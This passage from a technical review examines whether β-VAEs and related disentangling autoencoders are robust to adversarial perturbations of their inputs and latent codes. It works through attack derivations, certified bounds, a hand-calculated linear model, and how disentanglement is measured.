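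Willetts and colleagues built the Seatbelt-VAE, a model with several layers of codes, to recover the lost detail. They treat β as a measure of regularisation and do not claim that disentanglement itself protects the model.

### The best small change to an image

An attacker who wants only to cause damage doesn't need a target. *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* (Khan and Storkey, 2023) derives the best untargeted attack for very small changes to the image, which gives a way to measure an encoder's weakness without searching for an attack.

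Start with an encoder that outputs only a mean μ(x). For a small change d,

μ(x + d) ≈ μ(x) + J d,

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of how strongly each coordinate of the code responds to each pixel. The squared distance that the code moves is therefore

‖J d‖² = dᵀ Jᵀ J d = dᵀ G d, with G = JᵀJ.

The matrix G is the pullback metric, which measures a change to the image by how far it moves the code. Changes of the same size in pixels can have very different lengths under G, and the attacker wants the longest.

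A VAE also adds the noise σ(x) ⊙ η to this mean, and Khan and Storkey average over it. The terms that mix μ and σ vanish because the noise has mean zero, which leaves

G = J_μᵀ J_μ + J_σᵀ J_σ.

The attacker's problem is now to maximise dᵀ G d while keeping ‖d‖ = ε. At the maximum, a Lagrange multiplier argument gives

G d = s² d

for some number s². In other words, d is an eigenvector of G, a direction that G stretches without turning. Putting this back into the objective gives dᵀ G d = s²ε², so the best choice is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The square root s is the encoder's gain in that direction. With a gain of 3, a change of length 0.1 in the image moves the code by 0.3.

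The effect of a perturbation depends a lot on its direction. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and Khan and Storkey's encoder for them outputs 32 means and 32 standard deviations, so at most 64 independent directions in the image can affect the posterior to first order. Most of a random perturbation falls in the other 720 or more directions, while a perturbation along the top eigenvector lies entirely in the direction where the encoder is most sensitive.

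Khan and Storkey attacked ordinary VAEs by moving each image one step along the top eigenvector computed for it, with step sizes of about 0.52 and 0.74. On MNIST, FashionMNIST and CelebA, the images looked almost unchanged, but their reconstructions differed clearly from the originals. The larger step did more damage.

### How the gain changes with β

They then trained β-VAEs at 50 values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 10, on both MNIST and FashionMNIST. The largest eigenvalue of G, averaged over the test images, fell as β rose. A trend across 50 separately trained models is much harder to attribute to random starting weights than Lu and Chen's trend across five.

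However, 33 of the 50 β values are below 1, so much of the experiment tests models with less regularisation than an ordinary VAE. None of the values reaches 30 or 50, where Lu and Chen saw most of their loss of robustness. The two studies also apply β to different terms, since Khan and Storkey multiply the whole KL penalty by it.

Some of the fall in the eigenvalue probably comes from the codes shrinking, because the KL penalty pulls their means towards zero. If all the codes shrink by half, the gain halves and the eigenvalue falls to a quarter, but the encoder is no better at distinguishing an attacked image from a clean one. An encoder that ignores its input has an eigenvalue of zero, so it would count as perfectly robust by this measure.

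Khan and Storkey report a second score, the von Neumann entropy −Σₖ λₖ log λₖ, where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of G. They read a high value as a sign that a few directions dominate, and report that the entropy falls as β rises. This reverses the usual reading, because when the eigenvalues add up to 1, the entropy is highest when they are all equal. Without that normalisation, the entropy also depends on the eigenvalues' overall size and can fall simply because they all become small. The reported fall is therefore little independent evidence that the encoder's sensitivity becomes more even across directions.

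They also tested larger steps, moving images along the top five eigenvectors at 40 step sizes for four values of β and measuring the reconstruction error. At higher β, it took a larger step to change the error noticeably. But their formula for the attacked image multiplies the step size by both the eigenvalue and the eigenvector. If they applied it as written, the same nominal step changed the image more in a low-β model, where the eigenvalue is larger, and this alone could produce the result. This problem doesn't affect the trend in the eigenvalues.

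### Adding the decoder

In their supplement, Khan and Storkey replace ordinary distance in the code space with the change that a step causes in the decoder's output. The metric becomes

G = J_μᵀ D J_μ + J_σᵀ D J_σ,

where D is the decoder's own pullback metric, built from the decoder's Jacobian in the same way. The largest eigenvalue now describes how strongly the whole model, from input image to output image, amplifies a small change. Shrinking the codes no longer helps, because the decoder has to stretch them by the same factor to produce the same images.

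The largest eigenvalue of this combined metric also fell as β rose, on both datasets. This is better evidence than the encoder's eigenvalue alone, although a decoder that blurs everything would also make the combined eigenvalue small.

Khan and Storkey compute D for every model but report it only as part of the combined metric. Their results therefore cannot confirm or contradict a loss of latent robustness, because the combined gain can fall while the decoder's gain rises, provided the encoder's gain falls faster. Analyzing D at each β would be the closest thing to a direct check on Lu and Chen, and would need no new models.

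Khan and Storkey also found that larger β made the reconstructions too smooth. They suggest mixup training, in which the model learns from blends of pairs of images, to improve robustness without oversmoothing.

### Three values of β on photographs of faces

A third group, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), tested β-VAEs on real photographs in *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*. They trained models with β = 1, 5 and 10 on CelebA, which labels each face as young or old and as male or female. They then attacked 60 faces from each of the four combinations of these labels, all taken from the training set, where they expected the models to be most robust.

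The attacker looked for the change to the input that moved the latent code as far as possible, with a limit on how much any pixel could change. The changes were large enough to see, because smaller ones left some outputs undamaged and made comparison difficult. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues measured the distance between the attacked reconstruction and the model's own clean reconstruction, so a model wasn't penalized for reconstructions that were already blurry without an attack.

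By that measure, β = 5 was the most robust setting for all four groups. At β = 10, the models were roughly as vulnerable as at β = 1. This fits the rise and fall in robustness that Willetts and colleagues saw with a different model and attack.

The classifiers in the same study give a different picture of β = 10. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues trained one network to recognise gender and another to recognise age, and ran both on the reconstructions. Averaging their published accuracies over the four groups gives:

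| Classifier | Reconstructions | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Clean | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Gender | Attacked | 68% | 84% | 86% |
| Age | Clean | 85% | 87% | 87% |
| Age | Attacked | 65% | 83% | 82% |

Both higher values of β clearly beat β = 1 here, and they perform almost equally well. For gender, β = 10 was better than β = 5 in both male groups, by three faces out of 60 among young men and four among old men. Perhaps the attacked outputs at β = 10 changed a lot in ways that don't affect gender or age, such as the background or the lighting. The claim that robustness has already collapsed by β = 10 therefore depends on how one measures it. The results also appear to come from only one model for each β.

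Low reconstruction error on clean images did not guarantee robustness. Attacks damaged some well-reconstructed older faces more than poorly reconstructed younger ones. Old women, the smallest group in CelebA, were the least robust, and remained so at β = 5. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because men were more robust than women overall, although the dataset has fewer of them.

### Faces that drift towards the majority

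At β = 5, some attacked faces of old women and old men came out looking like members of the larger, younger groups. The age classifier's accuracy on old women fell from 90% on clean reconstructions to 77% on attacked ones. No other group lost more than about three percentage points at that β.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues show examples in which an old woman's attacked code landed among the codes of young women, and old men's attacked codes landed among those of young men or young women. They picked these cases because the switch was visible, so the examples don't show how common the effect is.

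The effect also complicates defining robustness as small damage to the output. In a smooth code space, a displaced code tends to decode to a plausible face, and most plausible faces in this dataset are young. The output can therefore have low error and no visible corruption but show someone of the wrong age. Someone using a β-VAE to clean up attacked images before classifying them would probably not notice the wrong age.

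### Do weak attacks flatter these models?

All of these results except the eigenvalues depend on how strong the attack was. The most doubtful result is probably that of *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, the 2025 comparison in which a β-VAE degraded more than two models given information about the true factors. It used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. Even with that attack, the ranking was not consistent, since the two other models also did relatively poorly in one test case.

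Searches with many steps can fail too. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* that existing attacks make autoencoders look more robust than they are, because the gradient vanishes on its way back to the input.

The attacker works out which pixels to change by taking the gradient of the damage at the output and multiplying it by each layer's transposed Jacobian in turn, from the last layer back to the first. Some layers have singular values near zero, so they almost erase the gradient in certain directions. If three layers in a row each shrink the relevant part of the gradient to a hundredth of its size, only a millionth is left at the input. The search then barely moves, or moves in a direction dominated by the other parts of the gradient.

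A tiny gradient shows that a tiny change to the image has little effect, but it is much weaker evidence about the larger changes that the attack budget allows. The model may be flat around the clean image and steep a short distance away, and an attacker who follows the gradient from the flat region will not find the steep one.

Their attack, GRILL, adds shorter routes for the gradient. Let δₖ be the distance between the clean and attacked activations after layer k, and δ* the distance between the clean and attacked outputs. In a network with n layers, GRILL maximises

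δ* · (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ₋₁).

By the product rule, the gradient of this expression is

(Σₖ δₖ) ∇δ* + δ* Σₖ ∇δₖ.

When ∇δ* vanishes, the second part can still guide the search, because the gradient from an early layer passes through fewer matrices before reaching the input. The factor δ* makes those contributions larger when the output is already changing. Dropping this factor weakened the attack on NVAE and DiffAE, two large autoencoders with badly conditioned layers.

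### What GRILL found on disentangling VAEs

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues trained a β-VAE and a TC-VAE (which adds a penalty on total correlation) on CelebA. They looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that damages every image it is added to, and scored each attack on 2,000 images.

| Model | Extra damage from GRILL, no defence | Extra damage from GRILL, defence active |
|---|---|---|
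| β-VAE | about level | up to 77.59% |
| TC-VAE | up to 12.66% | up to 34.96% |
| NVAE | 38.11% to 56.66% | up to 101.99% |

The percentages compare GRILL with the strongest earlier attack on the same model. Neither disentangling model had the extremely small singular values found in NVAE, so vanishing gradients probably hid little of their vulnerability. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues say the gain on the TC-VAE suggests their method has some other benefit.

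The defence in the last column acts after training. Before the decoder uses an image's code, the defence adjusts it by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that moves the code towards values that are likely under the model. The attacker knows about this step and optimises against the defended model. Earlier attacks became much less effective, while GRILL could still use the signal from layers that the defence doesn't affect. The total damage was lower with the defence, so the large percentages are increases on a smaller base.

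These results weaken any claim about how much damage a disentangling VAE can suffer at a given budget. Defences applied at inference time call for particular caution, because the older attacks did little more than half as much damage to the defended β-VAE as GRILL did at its most effective.

They affect the comparison between low and high β much less. The GRILL study does not test an ordinary VAE or vary β, so it doesn't show whether the older attacks overstate the robustness of high-β models more than that of others. A stronger attack would have to gain far more against the high-β models than against β = 1 to reverse the trend. GRILL gained nothing noticeable on the undefended β-VAE. It also differs from the attacks used by Willetts and colleagues, who tailored each distortion to one image and aimed at a specific target.

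This objection doesn't apply to Khan and Storkey's eigenvalues either, because they are computed directly from the Jacobian, without a search that could get stuck. But they describe only infinitesimal changes, so a model that is flat near the clean image and steep further out would look robust on that measure too. Running GRILL on models trained at several values of β, with perturbations tailored to each image, would cover the larger changes.

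## Can both results be true?

Both can be true, because the two attacks test different parts of the model. An input attack passes through the encoder and then the decoder, while a latent-code attack passes through the decoder alone. Training that makes the encoder less sensitive can therefore leave the decoder more sensitive. Whether this happens depends on how well the model still reconstructs its data, and how large the effect appears depends on the measure of damage.

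For small changes, the difference comes down to two Jacobians. Let J_μ be the Jacobian of the encoder mean and J_dec the Jacobian of the decoder. A change d to the input and a change δ to the code have roughly these effects:

- under an input attack, the code moves by J_μ d and the output by J_dec J_μ d;
- under a latent-code attack, the output moves by J_dec δ.

The encoder's gains are the singular values of J_μ, and the decoder's are those of J_dec. The largest encoder gain limits how far a small attack on the input can move the latent code, and the largest decoder gain limits how much a small attack on the code can change the output. If an attacker changes the input to alter the output, the effect depends on the product J_dec J_μ.

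### When a contracting encoder needs an expanding decoder

Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, so the images in a dataset lie on or near a thin curved surface in pixel space, the data manifold. Suppose that this surface has as many dimensions as the code and that the model reconstructs every image on it perfectly, so dec(μ(x)) = x. Differentiating along the surface gives

J_dec J_μ t = t

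for every direction t that stays within it. Along the surface, then, the two Jacobians multiply to the identity. If the encoder shrinks a step to a quarter of its length, the decoder has to stretch it fourfold to rebuild the image.

A training method that improved input robustness only by contracting the codes would reduce latent robustness by the same factor, whether or not the code was disentangled. This is the simplest reason to expect a trade-off. Some of the loss would also come from the scaling problem with a fixed budget ε.

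The argument covers only directions along the surface, but an input attacker can also use directions that leave it. Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, where x₂ = 0, and the encoder computes μ = x₁ + 5x₂. The decoder can rebuild every point exactly by returning (μ, 0), so its gain is 1. The encoder's gain is √26, about 5.1, because it reacts strongly to vertical changes that never occur in the data. Removing the 5x₂ term lowers the encoder's gain to 1 and leaves the decoder unchanged. Images have far more pixels than their codes have numbers, so an image encoder has many off-surface directions in which it could be made less sensitive.

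The argument also depends on good reconstruction. If the decoder recovers only part of each step, so that J_dec J_μ t = ct with c below 1, both gains can fall together. Reconstruction is normally imperfect at high β because strong regularisation makes it worse.

Either exception could explain Khan and Storkey's finding that the combined gain from input image to output image fell as β rose. If reconstruction were perfect, the combined gain along the data manifold would be exactly 1 at every β, so the fall must come from directions off the manifold, worse reconstruction, or both.

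### A guaranteed margin for input attacks

It is hard to say when an attack on a VAE has succeeded. Any change to the input changes the reconstruction slightly, and the encoder's noise changes it even without an attack. Camuto and colleagues deal with this by choosing a tolerance r. They call a model f r-robust to a change d if its output is more likely than not to stay within r of where it was:

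p( ‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ ≤ r ) > p( ‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ > r ).

For a VAE, they compare the noisy reconstruction of the attacked image with the noiseless reconstruction of the clean one:

Δ(x, d) = dec( μ(x + d) + σ(x) ⊙ η ) − dec( μ(x) ).

The margin R(x) is the size of input change below which Δ is more likely than not to have length r or less. A larger margin means a more robust model at that input. They prove that, for small changes,

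R(x) ≥ minⱼ σⱼ(x) · Φ⁻¹(p₀) / ‖J_μ(x)‖_F.

Here p₀ is the probability that the reconstruction lies within r without an attack, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The Frobenius norm ‖J_μ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared encoder gains. If the smallest σⱼ is 0.2, p₀ is 0.9 and the norm is 2, the guaranteed margin is 0.2 × 1.28 / 2, or about 0.13.

Camuto and colleagues first work out how far the code can move while the noisy reconstruction is still more likely than not to lie within r. They assume the worst possible decoder, in which the codes that reconstruct outside r begin at a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction where the encoder has the least noise. Even then, the code can move by minⱼ σⱼ · Φ⁻¹(p₀). They then divide this distance by the norm of the encoder's Jacobian to convert it into a distance in pixels.

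The intermediate result is about latent robustness, although they don't present it that way. It implies that a wider posterior protects against displaced codes as well as attacked images, as long as p₀ stays high. But this holds only if the noise is added after the attacker chooses the displacement. Lu and Chen's attacker works on a code that is already fixed and can check how the decoder decodes it, so the guarantee doesn't cover that attack.

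Several assumptions limit the bound:

- The encoder is Gaussian with uncorrelated noise, and the attack changes its mean but not its standard deviation. Camuto and colleagues checked this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where attacks through the mean did most of the damage.
- The encoder is close to linear over the size of the attack. For networks built from ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, this holds exactly within one linear region.
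- The clean reconstruction already satisfies the criterion. If p₀ is below one half, there is no margin to guarantee.

The last condition also depends on the decoder. As in Li and colleagues' formula, equal noise σ in every coordinate adds an expected squared error of about σ² Σⱼ wⱼ², where the wⱼ are the decoder gains. Camuto and colleagues show that choosing r above √2 times the square root of this error is enough to satisfy the criterion. (They call this condition necessary, but their argument uses Markov's inequality, which shows only that it is sufficient.) So a wide posterior combined with a sensitive decoder forces a looser tolerance.

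The bound doesn't depend on the scale of the codes. If all codes shrink fourfold, σ and J_μ shrink fourfold too, and the margin stays the same. The intermediate margin in code space does shrink, which is the same problem Lu and Chen's fixed budget has.

A larger β widens the posterior. Camuto and colleagues prove that the ideal posterior of a β-VAE is

q(z|x) ∝ p(z) · p(x|z)^(1/β),

so a high β discounts the evidence from the image and moves the posterior towards the prior. On MNIST, the margins they estimated by attacking the models grew as β rose. In a separate experiment they added a constant of up to 1 to σ while leaving β alone, and the margins grew again. This is good evidence that noise matters in its own right. They also warn that a very high β ruins the reconstructions, after which the model is never r-robust.

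Their evidence on the encoder's Jacobian is less clear. In the main text, they report that its norm fell as β rose on MNIST. In the appendix captions, they say it rose on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, yet still count this as support for the theory. The captions may be wrong, but the bound requires the norm to fall, or at least to rise more slowly than the noise.

### The same noise restrains the decoder

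A decoder that receives noisy codes performs better when small changes in the code have less effect on its output. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (Kumar and Poole, 2020) expresses this effect as an explicit penalty on the decoder's gains.

They start from the β-VAE objective and expand log p(x|z) to second order around the mean code. The first-order term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. For a decoder that predicts each pixel with Gaussian noise of variance 1, the second-order term reduces the objective by

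½ tr( J_decᵀ J_dec Σ ),

where Σ is the covariance of the posterior. They then solve for the best covariance:

Σ = ( I + J_decᵀ J_dec / β )⁻¹.

The encoder has to be precise in directions where the decoder is sensitive, and can be noisy elsewhere. Putting this covariance back into the objective leaves an ordinary autoencoder with two penalties, in which training minimises

½‖x − dec(μ(x))‖² + ½β‖μ(x)‖² + ½β log det( I + J_decᵀ J_dec / β ).

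The last term equals ½β Σⱼ log(1 + wⱼ²/β), where the wⱼ are the decoder gains. A gain of 3 contributes 1.15 at β = 1, 2.08 at β = 3 and 4.14 at β = 50. So a higher β penalises a sensitive decoder more heavily, contrary to what one would expect from the reciprocal argument.

The middle term has the opposite effect. It shrinks the codes towards zero, so the decoder must increase its gain to keep its reconstructions accurate. This term grows in proportion to β, while for a gain of 3 the penalty levels off at 4.5. It isn't obvious from the formula which effect is stronger.

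Camuto and colleagues use this objective to argue that a high β shrinks the encoder's Jacobian, but they write the middle term as ½β‖J_μ x‖². The two versions agree for a piecewise-linear encoder without constant offsets, where μ(x) = J_μ x. Even then, the term restricts the Jacobian only along the direction of the image x. An attacker can perturb the image in a different direction, where the gain may still be large even if ‖J_μ x‖ is small.

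Kumar and Poole's expansion is accurate when the decoder has little curvature or when β is small, because a small β keeps the codes near their means. On MNIST, the original and approximate objectives stayed close over a wide range of β, but the gap between them widened as β grew. The theory is therefore least reliable at high β, where Lu and Chen saw most of the loss of robustness.

### A linear model worked by hand

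If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the outcome can be calculated exactly. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, showed that the best linear VAE is the same as probabilistic principal component analysis, which models data as a few Gaussian factors plus noise of equal variance in every dimension. Each coordinate of the code then corresponds to one principal component, the direction of greatest variance left after earlier components are removed.

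They also point out that, in a Gaussian VAE, changing β has the same effect on training as changing the decoder's noise variance ν, apart from the learning rate. Dividing the β-VAE objective by β turns the squared error ‖x − dec(z)‖²/2ν into ‖x − dec(z)‖²/2βν, so β and ν matter only through their product. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) finds the same equivalence in the formula for how sensitive a nonlinear decoder is to each coordinate.

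For a direction in which the data have variance v, the solution of Lucas and colleagues gives

- decoder gain: √(v − βν),
- encoder gain: √(v − βν) / v,
- posterior variance: βν / v.

Kumar and Poole's objective gives the same result. With ν = 1 and a decoder gain w, the best encoder gain is w/(w² + β). The average loss is then ½βv/(w² + β) + ½β log(1 + w²/β), and setting its derivative to zero gives w² = v − β. In the linear case, the penalty on the decoder therefore dominates, and the decoder's gain falls as β rises.

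The numbers below are an original calculation from these formulas, not a published result. The calculation assumes Gaussian data with variances 10 and 2 in two directions, a code with two coordinates, and ν fixed at 0.5.

| | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder gain, variance-10 direction | 3.08 | 2.92 |
| Decoder gain, variance-2 direction | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| Encoder gain, variance-10 direction | 0.31 | 0.29 |
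| Encoder gain, variance-2 direction | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Both gains multiplied, variance-10 direction | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Both gains multiplied, variance-2 direction | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation of the clean reconstruction, variance-10 direction | 3.00 | 2.69 |
| Standard deviation of the clean reconstruction, variance-2 direction | 1.06 | 0.35 |

All four gains fall. In the variance-2 direction, the encoder's and decoder's gains each drop by 42%. The decoder's gain would have had to rise by 73% to keep their product the same. The model therefore becomes less accurate, recovering only a quarter of each step in that direction, down from three quarters.

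An attacker who perturbs the input to move the latent code uses the variance-2 direction, where the encoder is most sensitive. An attacker who perturbs the code to change the output uses the variance-10 direction, where the decoder's gain falls by only 5%. So β makes both the encoder and the decoder less sensitive, but it protects the encoder much more. The whole model also benefits less than the encoder, since its largest gain from input to output falls by only about 11%.

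Camuto and colleagues' bound gives a mixed verdict on the same two models. With a tolerance of r = 2, the guaranteed margin for input attacks rises from 0.77 to 1.10, while the intermediate margin in code space slips from 0.52 to 0.50. With r = 1, the β = 1 model has an input margin of 0.16 and the β = 3 model has none, because its own noise pushes the reconstruction out of bounds more than half the time. (The slight fall in code space is a fall in the guarantee only. It assumes the worst possible decoder, and the actual decoder has become less sensitive.)

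At β = 4, βν reaches 2 and the variance-2 direction disappears from the code. The encoder outputs the prior for that coordinate and the decoder ignores it, which is known as posterior collapse. The other direction stays in the code until β = 20.

Lucas and colleagues found a similar pattern in nonlinear VAEs on MNIST. When they fixed ν, which plays the role of β here, 3% of the 200 latent coordinates collapsed at ν = 0.1, 27% at ν = 1 and 90% at ν = 10. On CelebA the relationship was less regular, with 33%, 3% and 81% at the same values. The linear model predicts the general tendency fairly well, but not the behavior of a particular deep network.

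### Absolute and relative damage

In the example above, a latent-code attack of size 1 along the variance-2 direction moves the output by 1.22 at β = 1 and by 0.71 at β = 3, so the absolute damage falls. But the clean reconstructions also vary less at β = 3, and the relative damage, measured in standard deviations of the clean reconstruction, rises from 1.15 to 2.0.

Both descriptions are correct. If this direction encoded the length of a pen stroke, the β = 3 model would draw all strokes at nearly the same length. The attack would change the length by fewer pixels than before, but the change would be large relative to the remaining differences between digits. The image would therefore look less corrupted, but the stroke length would be harder to read correctly.

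In general, the relative damage from one latent unit is

√( v / (v − βν) ),

which is also 1 divided by the standard deviation of the code means. The attack looks stronger because the means have moved closer together while the budget has stayed the same. With a budget in proportion to their spread, the relative damage would be the same at every β and the absolute damage would fall even faster. The choice of spread matters, though. The means contribute a variance of (v − βν)/v and the encoder's noise contributes βν/v, so the variance of the sampled codes is always exactly 1. Scaling the budget to the sampled codes would change nothing.

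Relative damage becomes misleading close to collapse, because a model can look extremely fragile just before it becomes impossible to attack along the collapsing coordinate. At β = 3.9, the attack moves the output by only 0.22, but this is 6.3 standard deviations of the clean reconstruction. At β = 4, the decoder ignores the coordinate and the attack has no effect.

The disagreement also appears in the variance-10 direction, which an attacker would use to do the most absolute damage. As β rises from 1 to 3, the distance the attack moves the output falls from 3.08 to 2.92, but that distance divided by the overall spread of the clean reconstructions in both directions rises from 0.97 to 1.08.

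A third option is to compare the attacked output with the original input, which adds reconstruction error to the damage. In the variance-2 direction, the mean squared error without an attack is 0.125 at β = 1 and 1.125 at β = 3. A one-unit change to the code with a random sign adds 1.5 and 0.5 respectively, so the total is 1.625 in both cases. The totals match exactly only because of the numbers chosen. But the same attack can damage the β = 3 model less than, more than or as much as the β = 1 model, depending on what the output is compared with.

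This makes the published results easier to reconcile. An experimenter could measure how far the code moves and find better input robustness, then compare the damaged output with a faded reconstruction and find worse latent robustness. Both measurements would be accurate, even without any increase in decoder gain.

Lu and Chen used both PSNR, which is an absolute measure of pixel error, and SSIM, which behaves more like a relative measure because it divides by the contrast of the patches it compares. Extra blur could explain the fall in PSNR at high β, but only if they scored the outputs against the original images. Otherwise the absolute damage must have increased, which the linear model can't explain.

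### Why the linear model can't explain a β-TCVAE

A larger obstacle to explaining the 2023 result with the linear example is that the example describes a β-VAE, while Lu and Chen trained β-TCVAEs, which put extra weight only on the total correlation. In the linear model, that extra weight has no effect.

In an ordinary linear VAE at its optimum, with Gaussian data, the code means along different principal components are independent, and so is the encoder's noise. Each coordinate of the sampled code has mean 0 and variance 1. The aggregate posterior q(z) is therefore the standard Gaussian prior, so its total correlation is zero.

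The β-TCVAE objective is the ordinary VAE objective minus (β − 1) times the total correlation, which can't go below zero. The VAE optimum maximizes the VAE objective and already has zero total correlation, so it remains the optimum of the β-TCVAE for every β above 1. At β = 50, the gains are still 3.08 and 1.22 for the decoder and 0.31 and 0.61 for the encoder, and an attack of any given size does exactly the same absolute and relative damage as at β = 1.

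Any real effect of β on Lu and Chen's models must therefore come from something this linear model leaves out. The candidates are nonlinearity, their method of estimating the total correlation, and the optimization process used in training.

Nonlinearity matters because handwritten digits are not Gaussian. Their codes tend to form clusters, and clustered coordinates can depend on each other even when they are uncorrelated. The penalty could remove this dependence by spreading the clusters until they fill the code space evenly, with no gaps. The decoder would then have to change a 4 into a 9 over a short distance, which requires a high gain at the boundary. In that case, making the coordinates independent would increase absolute latent fragility. This is only a possible mechanism, and testing it would require measuring the decoder's gain near such boundaries.

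The way the total correlation was estimated may also have changed the effect of β. Lu and Chen trained on batches of 64 images, which may be small enough to cause the β-VAE-like behaviour that Willetts and colleagues warned of. If so, raising β would have penalised the whole KL term to some extent, and the linear β-VAE example would be relevant after all. Some of the harm would then be relative damage and lost accuracy, which have little to do with whether the coordinates are independent.

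Finally, training may not reach the optimum. Lucas and colleagues proved that the VAE objective adds no false local maxima in the linear case, but their proof doesn't cover nonlinear encoders or an added total-correlation penalty. In their nonlinear MNIST experiments, they trained ν from five different starting values. ν always ended between about 1.2 and 1.3, but the share of collapsed coordinates ranged from 23% to 74%. Where training starts can evidently make a large difference to how much of its code a model uses, even when the final noise level is almost the same. In Lu and Chen's experiment, a difference caused by the starting point could be mistaken for an effect of β.

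## Is disentanglement itself the cause?

A higher β makes the encoder noisier, changes the gains of both networks and blurs the reconstructions. It may also disentangle the code. To find out whether disentanglement itself affects robustness, researchers would have to measure it and vary it while holding the other factors fixed. Lu and Chen used β as a stand-in for disentanglement, but they didn't measure disentanglement or vary it independently of those factors.

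Most of the available evidence points to the encoder's noise as the cause, rather than disentanglement. For attacks with a Euclidean budget, there is also a short argument that aligning the latent axes with the factors makes no difference.

### Two ways to score a code

The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues proposed, starts from the factors. For each true factor, it equals

(I₁ − I₂) / H.

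Here I₁ and I₂ are the mutual information between the factor and its two most informative coordinates, and H is the factor's entropy, the number of bits needed to specify it. The MIG is the average over all factors.

Suppose the images differ in two independent yes-or-no factors, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A code that stores (a, b) has one bit about a in its first coordinate and none in its second, so the gap is 1. Another code stores (a + b, a − b). The sum reveals a only when it equals 0 or 2, which happens half the time, so it carries half a bit about a. The difference also carries half a bit, so the gap is 0, although the two coordinates together still determine a and b exactly.

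DCI disentanglement, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, starts from the coordinates. (The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.) Train a model to predict each factor from the code, and record how important each coordinate is for each prediction. Dividing a coordinate's importances by their sum gives shares p₁, …, p_K over the K factors, and the coordinate's score is

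1 + Σₖ pₖ log_K pₖ.

A coordinate that helps predict only one factor scores 1, and one that helps equally with all of them scores 0. With two factors, a coordinate whose importance is 90% for size and 10% for colour scores 0.53. The overall score is an average weighted towards the more important coordinates.

The two scores can disagree completely. If two coordinates each hold a perfect copy of a, MIG's gap for a is 0, but both coordinates have a DCI score of 1. If one coordinate stores a + 2b and the others store nothing, the gap is 1 for both factors, while the DCI score should be close to 0. Such extremes seem to be uncommon in practice. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) compared six scores and found that MIG and DCI were among the pairs that agreed most closely, though the level of agreement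 varied by dataset.

Some work on classifiers uses "disentanglement" in another sense. In *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) separate features that survive an attack from features that don't, and one of their scores is the resulting gap in accuracy under attack. Such a score measures robustness by construction, so it can't be used to test whether disentanglement causes robustness.

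### How much does β decide?

Locatello and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a disentangled code from unlabelled images alone. For any set of independent factors with a joint density, infinitely many invertible functions mix the factors so that every output depends on every input, yet leave their joint distribution unchanged. A rotation can do this for standard Gaussian factors. For other distributions, one can convert each factor to a standard Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate, and convert back.

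One process can then generate images from the original factors, and another can generate exactly the same images from the mixed factors. The images contain no evidence about which set of factors is real, and a code that is disentangled with respect to one set is entangled with respect to the other. Disentanglement can still succeed in practice, but the theorem means that success depends on built-in preferences of the model that happen to suit the data.

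Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods (including the β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE), six regularisation strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting. They then tried to predict each model's disentanglement score from its settings. Method alone explained 37% of the variance in scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed.

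They conclude that the method matters less than the seed and the strength. This is true of the seed and strength combined, but the method's 37% is larger than the 22 points that strength adds. The seed's share is a problem for Lu and Chen, who apparently trained one model per β. With that much random variation, their β = 50 model could easily have been less disentangled than their β = 10 model.

Locatello and colleagues also found no consistent rule for choosing the strength. When they picked the setting that scored best for one seed, it matched or beat a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and score. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, barely better than guessing, when the score was also different.

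They also found that as the regularisation got stronger, the total correlation of the sampled codes generally fell, as intended, but that of the code means generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between the means directly. They estimated both total correlations by fitting Gaussians.

Encoder noise can lower the total correlation of the sampled codes while their means stay as correlated as before. Suppose two code means have variance 0.5 each and a correlation of 0.8, and the encoder adds independent noise of variance 0.5 to each. The sampled codes then have a correlation of only 0.4, and their Gaussian total correlation is 0.09 nats, compared with 0.51 for the means. Since researchers usually take the mean as the representation, training a β-TCVAE can reduce its total correlation penalty by adding noise, without making the representation any more disentangled.

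### β as a control of overlap

Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, give a more direct account of what β does in a β-VAE. They show that when the prior and the encoder are both Gaussian, the β-VAE objective is equivalent, up to a rescaling of the code by √β and a constant, to

L(x) + ½(β − 1) log det S(x),

where L(x) is the ordinary VAE objective and S(x) is the covariance of the posterior. The extra term grows as the posterior gets wider. A β above 1 therefore rewards noise, and the posteriors of different images overlap more.

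Mathieu and colleagues argue that a useful code needs enough overlap to avoid becoming a lookup table, but not so much that it becomes empty. This would explain why a large β does not always help disentanglement.

The extra term doesn't depend on the direction of the axes, and neither does the rest of the objective when the prior is the usual isotropic Gaussian. If we rotate every posterior and the decoder reverses the rotation before using the codes, the reconstructions don't change. The KL penalty doesn't change either, because the prior is the same in every direction. The objective therefore has the same value for a disentangled code and for any rotation of it.

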